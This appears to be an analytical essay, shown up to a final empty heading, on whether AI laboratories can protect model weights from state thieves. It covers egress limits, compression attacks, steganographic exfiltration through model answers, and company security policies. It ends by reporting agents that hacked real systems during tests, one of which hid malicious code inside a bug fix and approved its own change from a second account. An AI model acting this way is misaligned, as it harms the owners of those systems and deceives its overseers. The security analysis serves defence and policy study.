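Thiergart and colleagues list three questions that could change the design, including whether private companies can vet their own staff. That doubt matters less for the impossibility version than for the infeasibility version, because the impossibility version also covers defences that a government runs with its own powers of investigation. But governments have had disloyal employees too, so official clearance would reduce the danger from insiders without removing it.

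They also do not know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in the data that a laboratory brings in. A model needs training data from outside, so even an air-gapped network must have a way to bring files in. An attacker could plant text or code that makes a model behave badly or compromises the systems reading it. The draft requires staff to hold incoming data in a separate area and screen it, but it also says that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries and that the problem needs research breakthroughs. Of the three questions, this is the most serious obstacle to refuting the impossibility version. However, poisoned data only gives the attacker influence inside the system, and the attacker would still have to get the weights out past the egress limit.

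The last question is whether encryption can protect links between distant sites from a top-tier state. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every such link, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. If that is not enough, laboratories would have to physically move large amounts of data between sites, which could make it impractical to train one model across several places. A laboratory could avoid the problem by keeping the whole job in one facility, though this might slow training, so the answer mainly affects how convenient a secure system could be.

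### How long it takes to copy a large file

An egress limit is promising because it lets defenders calculate how long a theft would take instead of guessing at the attacker's skill. If the model takes up *M* bytes and the link out of the enclave carries at most *r* bytes a second, a thief who takes over the entire link needs at least *M*/*r* seconds to copy the model. For a 2-terabyte model, that is about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, or 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second. Finding more zero-days in the laboratory's software would not speed up the copying, provided that the limiting device works and the data has no other way out.

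A link limited to 100 kilobytes a second can still carry a lot of text. If each person receives 5,000 words a day from a model, at about six bytes a word, the link could serve almost 290,000 people. It could serve fewer if they needed images, audio or AI agents that write code all day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. They admit that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that people need from it.

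#### Compression

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) describes a way to shrink the file that a thief has to move. Developers already compress models, but they need the compressed version to run efficiently. A thief doesn't, so he can compress the weights until the model barely works, copy the result, and then repair the damage with further training on his own machines. The paper claims that attackers could compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. With a compression factor of *c*, the time needed to copy weights of size *M* at rate *r* falls to *M*/(*c* × *r*).

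| Egress limit | No compression | 16 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 1.4 days | 5.6 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 14 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 kilobyte a second | 63 years | 4 years | 231 days |

The lower figure has better support than the higher one. In the main experiment, the researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 1.15 bits per parameter. After repairing it with about 0.01 percent as much data as its original training used, they measured a drop of only 1.6 percent in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. If the original model stored 16 bits per parameter, they compressed it about 14 times, slightly less than the 16 they report. The claim that larger models compress even better rests mostly on how closely the compressed parameters matched the originals. The researchers extrapolated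 from that match to get their highest estimate, 160 times for a 70-billion-parameter model, and did not show that a repaired model of that size performed well.

Companies often run models at reduced precision, so some of the compression may already have happened. If a 2-terabyte file already stored only 8 bits per parameter, reducing it to 1.15 bits would make it about seven times smaller, and stealing it at 100 kilobytes a second would take 33 days instead of 14. Nobody has published such a compression experiment on a frontier model. A cautious designer should assume that compression works and set a lower bandwidth limit. At 1 kilobyte a second, the theft would still take the original 231 days even with hundredfold compression, and by the same rough calculation the link could still carry text for almost 2,900 people.

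A long copying time also gives the defender more chances to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the thief's chance of finishing after *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent, a thief who needs 231 days has about a 10 percent chance of success, while one who needs 14 days has about an 87 percent chance. An egress limit that is too loose for the available compression may therefore give much less protection than it seems to. A constant *p* is a simplification, since a skilled attacker may become harder to detect after learning how the monitoring works.

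#### Several copies and a single disk

The calculation so far assumes one link. If a laboratory keeps the same model in ten enclaves and a thief gets into all of them, he can copy a different tenth from each and finish in a tenth of the time. The single-facility rule does not prevent this, because it allows any number of enclaves. Designers would have to apply the limit to all the links combined, or keep fewer copies. Breaking into ten enclaves would be more work, though, and give the defenders more chances to catch him.

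Physical removal is a more serious weakness. A disk that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, and an egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying it out. Under the SL5 design, staff would sometimes even have a legitimate reason to take such disks out of a building, because they would need to carry weights between enclaves. Encryption helps unless the thief also gets the key, in which case the defence depends on escorts, inspections and two-person control. RAND's description of SL5 includes data transfer rules strict enough to prevent even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

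Someone could also tamper with the device that enforces the limit. RAND's experts considered suppliers among the routes most open to a top-tier state, and a device that secretly sent data faster than its rated speed would invalidate the calculation. The device's job is simple, so it should be easier to inspect and test than a general-purpose computer. A laboratory could also put two devices from different manufacturers in series, as the draft already requires for encryption between sites.

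RAND includes a hardware limit on output among its measures for SL4, but the experts argued heatedly about it. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in where models are used. A few thousand researchers could work within a tight limit, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could not.

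### Checking the answers of a public model

A company that sells access to its model cannot limit outgoing data to a few kilobytes a second. Hundreds of gigabytes may pass in and out of its data centres every day, and someone who controls a server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* presents a method that greatly reduces how much data can be hidden this way.

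The method checks a language model's answer by generating it again and comparing the two versions. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value, called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the customer's request and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost exactly the same answer. A thief who controls the server has to change some of the tokens to encode his data, and the changes show up in the comparison.

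Even on an honest server, the repeated calculation may not exactly match the original, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The researchers measured how much honest runs vary. A separate verification server, with its own hardware and software, estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token and flags answers that deviate too far. The thief can hide data only within the small differences that also occur by accident. Checking a finished answer is more efficient than generating it because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. Mathematical proofs that a server ran the right model would offer stronger guarantees, but for models on the scale of Meta's Llama 2 they take hundreds or thousands of seconds per token.

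The team tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the share of the output that could carry hidden information to less than 0.5 percent, which would slow a thief at least 200-fold. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

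This result is encouraging, but it comes from models much smaller than those at the frontier. Compression would also help this thief. If he could shrink the weights 16 times, the theft would take less than two weeks instead of 200 days. The false alarm rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as 1 in 100 in its summary and 1 in 10,000 in its list of contributions. A company that answers millions of requests a day could face hundreds of false alarms a day at the lower rate, or tens of thousands at the higher one. The method fails if the attacker also controls the verification server, and it cannot stop thefts that don't pass through the model's answers. The paper presents the method as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5.

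### How much of the impossibility version survives

The evidence does not support the strong form of the impossibility claim, that a determined state would almost certainly succeed against any defence. The breaches show that top-tier states have defeated many systems, including some isolated ones, but not how often such attacks fail. Most of the highest scores from RAND's experts are for attacks on companies with basic protection. If the only link out of an enclave would take months to transfer the model, a state would have to get it out another way, and nobody has shown that it nearly always could.

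RAND's judgement that SL5 was not possible in 2024 also supports the claim less than it seems to. Its team wrote that many of the necessary products still had to be developed, but that it had avoided measures that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The obstacle it described was therefore unfinished engineering, which enough money might overcome. However, in the later draft, Thiergart and colleagues think that screening outside data will take breakthroughs.

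The weaker version of the claim is that a top-tier state's chance of success would stay above an acceptable level whatever the defence. This could still be true. No one is known to have built an SL5 system or tested one against an attack of the right scale, and some of the parts are missing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. The resulting list includes chips that protect models while they run, tamper-proof hardware modules for weights, and agreed specifications for the most demanding kind of simulated attack. Without such specifications, a laboratory that built an SL5 system would have no accepted way to show that it worked.

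Whether theft can be prevented depends partly on how many attempts a government is willing to let succeed. If it would accept one in three, a single isolated site, a tight limit on outgoing data and carefully chosen staff might be enough. If it would accept only one in a hundred, it would have to be very sure that no two employees could be recruited by a foreign state and that nobody had tampered with the device that limits outgoing data. Both are hard to prove, and more computing power or thicker walls would not prove them. These risks are a better argument that theft is impossible to prevent than the long history of hacked networks.

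They also have a stronger case if a "usable" model means one that serves the public. Such a model needs a high-bandwidth connection to strangers, and the best published method for policing that connection has worked only on models of up to 30 billion parameters. State theft may therefore be much harder to prevent for models on sale than for those a laboratory keeps to itself, though the unreleased models may be the ones most worth stealing.

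## Can a private company protect its weights from states and still compete?

Even if a sufficient defence exists, a company might be unable to run it without losing customers or falling behind its rivals. People who hold this infeasibility version of the claim can cite two pieces of evidence. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a policy that many people had read as a promise to protect its most capable models from states whatever its competitors did.

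### RAND's verdict on SL5

RAND concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that realising all of its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Anthropic quoted both phrases when it announced its new policy, as did Karnofsky in his own post.

The word "currently" ties the first sentence to 2024, when some of the necessary technology was immature. In mid-2024, RAND described confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, as not ready for production but feasible in the near term. The second sentence names a likely helper, which suggests that RAND thought the job could eventually be done.

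Neither sentence is about competition. RAND studied only measures that AI companies can take themselves, so it did not examine what government help a company would need or whether that help would be enough.

A company that sells its model would have more trouble with another item in the SL5 benchmark, which puts the weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use". RAND wrote that companies would need more research before they could serve customers at SL5. It recommended developing a machine-learning counterpart to the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without revealing them.

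RAND's remarks about the drawbacks of tighter security support the infeasibility version better than the two quoted sentences do. Even SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than lower levels. The company must also vet its investors and put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in the service. But among the measures for SL4 and SL5, the experts disagreed most about those that would heavily burden productivity and culture, and their estimates of both the drawbacks and the benefits differed widely. The study is good evidence that SL5 would hurt a company, but it does not establish that the company would lose its place at the frontier.

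### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In early versions, the company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.1, published in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and a separate one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The expected protection against state-backed hackers would have been due once a model reached either threshold.

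Two months later, version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to guard against depended little on theft. For instance, someone who wanted to give many people an unguarded model would more likely find a way round its safety filters than steal it. The change left defence against state-recruited employees to ASL-4 and above.

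Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic explained that the old policy had committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. It argued that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The table shows how the two differ on weight security.

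| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help better-resourced groups to make new and far more destructive ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
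| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and log all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, with top-tier states among the attackers |

In the bottom row, the company promises only to research how to stop the strongest states. The recommendation for the industry covers attackers backed by top-tier states, but only at SL4, which RAND designed to stop most of those states' standard operations, not their top-priority ones. Anthropic's text partly explains this limit. Developers would need to defend only against attackers outside a credible safety regime, and states in the same regime would not have to treat each other as potential thieves. SL4 might be enough against the remaining states if all the strongest ones joined, but if one of the strongest stayed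 out and made the weights a top priority, RAND's scale would call for SL5.

An appendix to the policy gives the clearest sign that competition is the obstacle. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their standard, delaying if necessary. The company makes no promise to delay when its competitors are close and less careful.

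The argument about weak competitors applies to weight theft because a thief can pick the least protected of several similar models, so one company's spending on security may only lead the thief to steal from another. This does not happen when one company is far ahead, which is the case Anthropic's promise to delay covers. A company also has a selfish reason to guard its weights, since theft would give its work to a rival, so weight security is less of a collective problem than most other safety measures.

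Later revisions kept this structure. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched the moonshot projects and made explicit that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it to. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, keeps the split and both recommendations of SL4, and defines the threshold for automated research more exactly. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. These definitions affect when the recommendation applies but do not commit the company to following it.

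### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky's personal post, unlike the policy, explains why Anthropic thought it could not reach the higher standard alone. In early 2026, the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the highest thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from states by then without a pause, potentially lasting years, or security so strict that it would have a similar effect.

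He then argues that it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down alone. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat its pause as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also does not expect a pause to shock governments into action, because a developer may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for example, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped work during such a period would appear to be raising a false alarm.

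Karnofsky also thinks the old promise did harm inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the top thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which put great pressure on its staff to conclude that no model had. He does not believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. The promise also hurt planning, since staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste effort or improve security step by step and hope the deadline would come late.

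Only the part about timing is a claim about security. Whether it would help for one company to pause alone is a question of strategy. Someone who thinks Anthropic should have paused can still accept the infeasibility version, and proving that a pause would be futile would not prove that security requires one.

The claim about timing rests largely on Karnofsky's judgement. He has worked at Anthropic full-time since January 2025, mainly on this policy, and presumably knows a lot about what its security staff can achieve. But he had also been pushing for the change for about a year. He also says that when he first promoted such policies, he already considered state-proof weights unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, so he did not form this view by trying to prepare for ASL-4. He refers readers to RAND for the measures a company would need, so his verdict and RAND's are not fully independent.

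Karnofsky's claim is also limited to a period ending in about early 2028. A company that cannot secure its weights against states in two years may be able to in five, and starting in 2024 rather than 2026 would have given it two more years. His argument therefore supports the infeasibility version for a company that develops automated research quickly and has not prepared, but it is much weaker support for the claim that no private company could ever protect its weights from states.

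### What isolation would cost

#### Sales

In the online discussion that followed Habryka's comment, one participant claimed that Anthropic could get its weights out of internet-connected data centres only by shutting down its consumer product, and that this would cost the company 99 percent of its income. The commenter gave no source or calculation, and the figure is probably emphasis rather than an estimate. Estimating the loss would require a breakdown of Anthropic's income by type of customer and some idea of how many customers would accept a model they could use only on an isolated site.

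If a company that sells answers over the internet disconnected all its models, it would lose most of its sales, including those to businesses that connect their own software. But it could protect its best model by isolating only that one and continuing to sell older ones. If the older models brought in a share *q* of what the newest would have earned, isolation would cost the company a fraction 1 − *q* of its online income. With *q* at 70 percent, the loss would be 30 percent. It would reach 99 percent only if customers had almost no use for the older models.

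Nobody outside the companies can say what *q* is, and it would not stay constant. Customers might put up with a model three months behind the best on the market, but many would leave if it was a year behind. The loss therefore depends on how long the company keeps its best model to itself and on whether its rivals do the same.

Selling isolated installations to a few customers would not solve the problem either. Another participant in the discussion noted that the US government had used Claude to process classified information, presumably on special servers, and suggested that servers secure enough for this must also be able to protect the weights. The reply was that Anthropic also keeps the same weights in many ordinary data centres. A thief can therefore target one of those copies instead of the government's.

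#### Research speed

Isolating the weights also makes work harder for a company's own researchers. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secured unless the company drastically cut the number of people with authorised access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that researchers could work through restricted interfaces that let them use the model but not copy it, which would ease the trade-off between security and research.

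The draft by Thiergart and colleagues follows the same idea. Outside the weight enclaves, researchers can try out code without a full human review, which should spare much everyday work from the slowest procedures. But screening incoming data would cause delays everywhere, because it covers every kind of material a model might read, and people have to review at least a sample of what the filters flag.

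The limit on outgoing data might do the most harm to training across several sites, because it would block the constant exchange of updates that such training now depends on. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may be infeasible and offer one speculative alternative, in which staff would carry each day's updates between sites on encrypted disks. A laboratory whose largest training runs no longer fit at any single site would have to accept smaller runs or find a new method.

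How much of a slowdown a company can tolerate depends on its lead. Suppose it is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and security slows its progress by a fraction *f*. The rival then catches up in *L*/*f* months. If the lead is six months, the rival would catch up in two and a half years with a 20 percent slowdown, and in six months with a complete halt. It could catch up sooner if the company's progress speeds up its later progress, as automated research might. Much of the disagreement about feasibility is about the size of *f*, which Karnofsky evidently expects to be close to one. No company has reported measuring it for an SL5 system.

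#### Buildings and chips

RAND warned that some SL5 measures might take years and would require companies to rethink how they build data centres. Money alone cannot remove the delay, because a chip's security features have to be in its design before production begins. A laboratory must therefore state its requirements while engineers are still planning the chip. If it waits until the chip is on sale, it can only hope that the next generation will include them. Thiergart and colleagues add that a laboratory cannot gain influence over a manufacturer's plans after they are made.

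A commenter in the same online discussion made a much stronger claim, again without evidence, that moving Anthropic's weights onto state-proof servers would halt its frontier training for months, if not years. A company could keep training in its old data centre while it built a new one, unless it needed to move before the new site was ready or the new site took chips, electricity and engineers that it could not spare. Starting early makes both problems less likely. RAND similarly suggested that a company in a hurry should start on the slowest measures for the higher security levels while it was still completing the lower ones.

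#### Staff

The limits on vetting are partly legal. A private employer can check what employees disclose only against sources it may lawfully use, while a government investigator has wider powers and can consult intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and describe their scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to official clearance.

The rules would also make jobs less attractive. At the third of the five sensitivity levels, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they would have to give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they would face restrictions after leaving the company. A researcher who disliked these conditions could move to a competitor that did not impose them. Neither a larger budget nor an earlier start would entirely solve this problem.

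### Keeping the best model inside the company

The simplest reply to the infeasibility version is that a company doesn't have to sell its most valuable model, which may be worth more to it in internal use. The machines that hold the weights then don't need an internet connection, as they would for a public service. Thiergart aims to give laboratories the option of SL5 for their "core internal operations", according to MATS, a research training programme in which she runs a stream.

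Karnofsky partly anticipated this reply. His example of security so strict that it resembles a pause is deploying models only in very limited settings. The disagreement is about what happens to a company that does this. If its progress depends mostly on income from customers and on what it learns from them, withdrawing its best model will slow it down a great deal. If the model does much of the research itself, the company may keep advancing without selling it, while a rival that sells an equally good model has to divide its computing power between research and customers. The company could still earn money from older models. The second case becomes more plausible as models get better at research, which is also when their weights become more tempting to a state.

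A company could also isolate a model for its first months and release it once a better one had replaced it internally. The released model would be easier for states to steal but less valuable to them. This would not help if the model were still dangerous in the wrong hands, as it might be if it could help design weapons.

A company that kept pace with its rivals in this way would refute the infeasibility version only for internal models. It would also have to vet its own staff well enough without outside help, which Thiergart and colleagues doubt a company can do.

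### Preparing before the decision

The SL5 Task Force's second answer is to separate preparation from use. A laboratory would spend several years preparing buildings, chips and procedures, but would turn on the full restrictions only when it judged them necessary. Once the preparations are finished, in 2028 or 2029, turning them on should take no more than six months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months.

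With the work divided this way, preparation would mostly take money and management time, and the company's researchers could go on working much as before. The large loss of speed would begin only with activation. But the company would have to decide up to six months before it needed the protection, without knowing exactly when its model would become a top target. A state that saw the change coming would also have a reason to steal the weights before it took effect.

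The Task Force is not optimistic about the default path. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, current best practice at the laboratories falls short of SL5, and without a special effort SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research does. This is close to Karnofsky's view. Two years from his post is early 2028, the start of the Task Force's target period, which ends nearly two years later. Karnofsky and the Task Force disagree mainly about whether an early, coordinated effort could change the default, and about how much a company would lose by joining it.

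The best evidence on that question would come from a prototype in which researchers could do realistic work and measure the loss of speed directly. The SL5 Task Force announced in a notice to prospective trainees, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, that it would build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier laboratories within the year, which it called a massive research and engineering project. The prototype is still a plan, and the involvement of the laboratories' security staff does not commit their employers to using the result.

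A finished SL5 site would refute the infeasibility version's claim that a company cannot organise the defence. But the laboratory might still refuse to use it while rivals worked without restrictions, so the version's other claim, that a company cannot protect its weights and still compete, would remain open.

### What a government could change

Governments could help by paying for the defence, vetting the staff or requiring every competitor to adopt the same defence, each of which would remove a different obstacle.

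Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Nevo also worked on the RAND study that found SL5 out of reach in 2024, which is another reason not to treat that finding as permanent. Like the Task Force, he wants to create an option that could be used against the most capable states if it becomes strategically important. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, names the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation among the relevant bodies, and argues that each recommended step would be worth taking even before the agencies had set up a joint process. Public money could pay for products that no laboratory would develop alone, but it would do little about slower research, because researchers would still have to wait for approvals.

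Official vetting would help companies screen for people recruited by foreign states, which is the weakness private employers are least able to fix. Thiergart and colleagues mention three ways to get this help: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal authority. They do not claim that any of these would be sufficient, but a company with such help could at least use something better than references and public records.

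If a company could reach a sufficient defence only with public money or official vetting, the infeasibility version would be true of companies acting alone but not of companies in general, since a company with that help would still be private and competing. RAND's sentence about the national security community supports only the claim that a company cannot do this without the government, which is much weaker than the claim that a company cannot do it at all.

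If the law required the same security of all developers, security would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage, though SL5 would be no cheaper or faster to build. Anthropic favours something similar, and says in its policy that third parties, ideally acting under national regulation, should decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is good enough. Under a law that covered all developers, the infeasibility version would apply only to companies whose rivals are free to spend less on security.

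The law may be difficult to pass. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care enormously about which practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and they find it much easier to require what developers already do. If he is right, lawmakers may wait for a company to show that SL5 is workable, while companies wait for a law that would make it affordable. A working prototype might persuade both to act, and funding one would cost a government less than equipping every laboratory.

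A national law would still not bind foreign rivals, and Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. An agreement among all the leading AI powers would reduce the competitive disadvantage of security and, if its members kept to it, the number of capable thieves. But the states that the laboratories are trying to keep out would have to agree to it and honour it.

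## How well do the laboratories protect their weights today?

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose. In an appendix on weight security, the company acknowledged that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack with new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer currently protects against both. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post on ai.rud.is, summarises the appendix.

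A company has little to gain from telling thieves that it may not be able to keep them out, so the admission is strong evidence about Anthropic's own security. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because Anthropic cannot inspect their defences and has reasons to describe the problem as industry-wide. A shortcoming looks less bad if every company shares it, and a shared weakness also supports Anthropic's case for rules that bind all developers.

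### What ASL-3 security is meant to stop

Anthropic's protections follow its ASL-3 Security Standard. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, the standard covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It also covers attacks by state programmes, but only if they use broad techniques that don't single Anthropic out. It excludes states that specifically target the company, whether with novel attacks or through a compromised employee, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

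A state that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies is therefore in scope, but a state that spends a year studying Anthropic's network is not. On RAND's scale, this excludes OC5 operations and probably most OC4 operations, since a hundred people working for a year would normally have a specific target.

Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected further tests to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A government with its own weapons scientists, for example, gains little from a model that can help an undergraduate make a known weapon. This argument is about which thefts would be dangerous, so it does not imply that Anthropic was unable to keep such a state out. It also does not cover a state that wants the model for its industry or AI research.

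#### The May 2025 change

Before May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's history of its revisions. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. An engineer with the right permissions therefore counts as sophisticated however careless they are. The exclusion covers the employees a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit.

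When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in the same month, it conceded that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

The change also affected the dispute over Habryka's claim that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights. Someone at Anthropic replied that the May update had made clear that this threat was out of scope. In another reply, an employee had the impression that the company was highly protected against everyone in scope, including staff at partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The employee added that this was not their decision and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security. Neither reply settles whether Habryka was right about the defences.

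#### The controls in place

According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls on the weights, including a cap on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access, a rule that machines run only approved software, and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged cloud accounts. These are serious measures, and several resemble parts of the SL5 draft. But the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the bandwidth cap applies everywhere or is tight enough to matter.

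Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is not equally mature, and its models' capabilities are improving faster than its defences. It also thinks that closing other ways of using a model without safeguards, for example by checking customers more strictly, makes theft more attractive by comparison.

### What the other developers commit to

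The most systematic comparison of the laboratories is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. It examines twelve companies' safety frameworks, the public policies in which they explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. It scores each company from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, which the researchers based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

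Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 percent, and OpenAI was second with 33. Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. These totals are a poor measure of security against theft because they also cover matters such as board oversight and the discovery of new risks. The study's findings on "containment", its term for security against theft and against models that copy themselves out, are more useful. They describe the frameworks as they stood before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026.

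| Developer | What its framework offered on weight security | What the assessors found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The ASL-3 standard described above | A definition of ASL-4 security |
| OpenAI | Detailed measures for models of "High" capability, including independent security audits | A statement of how much security is enough, and details for models of "Critical" capability |
| Google DeepMind | RAND security levels matched to capability thresholds, with reasons | Proof that its measures would reach those levels |
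| Meta | Access limits that depend on capability, down to "a small number of experts" | Almost any description of the measures themselves |
| xAI | "Appropriate information security standards" | Any detail about what those standards involve |

Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest to relate to the inevitability claim, because each RAND level specifies an attacker. However, the company recommends the levels without firmly promising them, and Stelling and colleagues found that its framework relies heavily on discretionary wording. OpenAI scored lowest of the twelve on stating a security target, at 10 percent, although it described its measures about as fully as Anthropic did. The language quoted from xAI would fit almost any attacker, but xAI's security isn't necessarily poor, since a company may do more than it publishes.

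Two of the highest scores illustrate that a company can describe its security well without protecting its weights well. Amazon got 74 percent for describing its security measures, partly because it devoted nearly three pages to them and named its encryption standards. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, got 90 percent for stating its security targets, one of which is to make it "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored attacker could obtain the weights. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Even if the score is fair, it reflects an ambitious target and does not show that G42's weights are harder to steal than Google's.

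The study gave companies lower scores for showing, in their frameworks, that their measures were good enough to meet their own targets. Amazon got 50 percent because it uses formal methods, a mathematical way of checking that a system behaves as specified, on some of its security measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 25 percent for testing theirs, and eight of the twelve companies got 10 percent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders verify their security, and Anthropic planned its audits without firmly committing to them.

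The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security. The report reviews published research, so it too depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. It adds that developers lack governments' classified information about threats. A laboratory may therefore not know whether it has become a top-priority target, which makes it harder to decide when to adopt stricter measures.

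### Audits and outside tests

In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking one of Anthropic's defences, the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

In RAND's terms, one capable person working for a few weeks is an OC2 effort. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a tester working with the company's cooperation may start with knowledge and access that a thief would have to acquire. The tester also targeted the monitoring of AI agents, not the barriers around the weights. Still, if one person could find several vulnerabilities in three weeks, a team of a thousand working for years would probably find more.

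Anthropic's current policy provides for two other kinds of outside review. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether those procedures worked. Outside experts may also review a Risk Report with almost nothing redacted and publish their opinion of its reasoning. Anthropic must arrange this second kind of review if a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Neither kind requires anyone to test the company's security by attacking its systems.

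No public test has had a top-tier state attack a laboratory's defences. Governments have tested AI models for hacking ability, but those tests don't measure whether a laboratory can resist hackers.

### When the laboratories' own agents broke out

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by the laboratories broke into other people's computer systems. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems while an outside organisation was testing their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and that someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape from a sandbox, an isolated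 environment for running software safely.

A few days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a further case from its own testing. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and had deliberately given them internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project by hiding it inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve its own change.

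#### What the incidents show about internal controls

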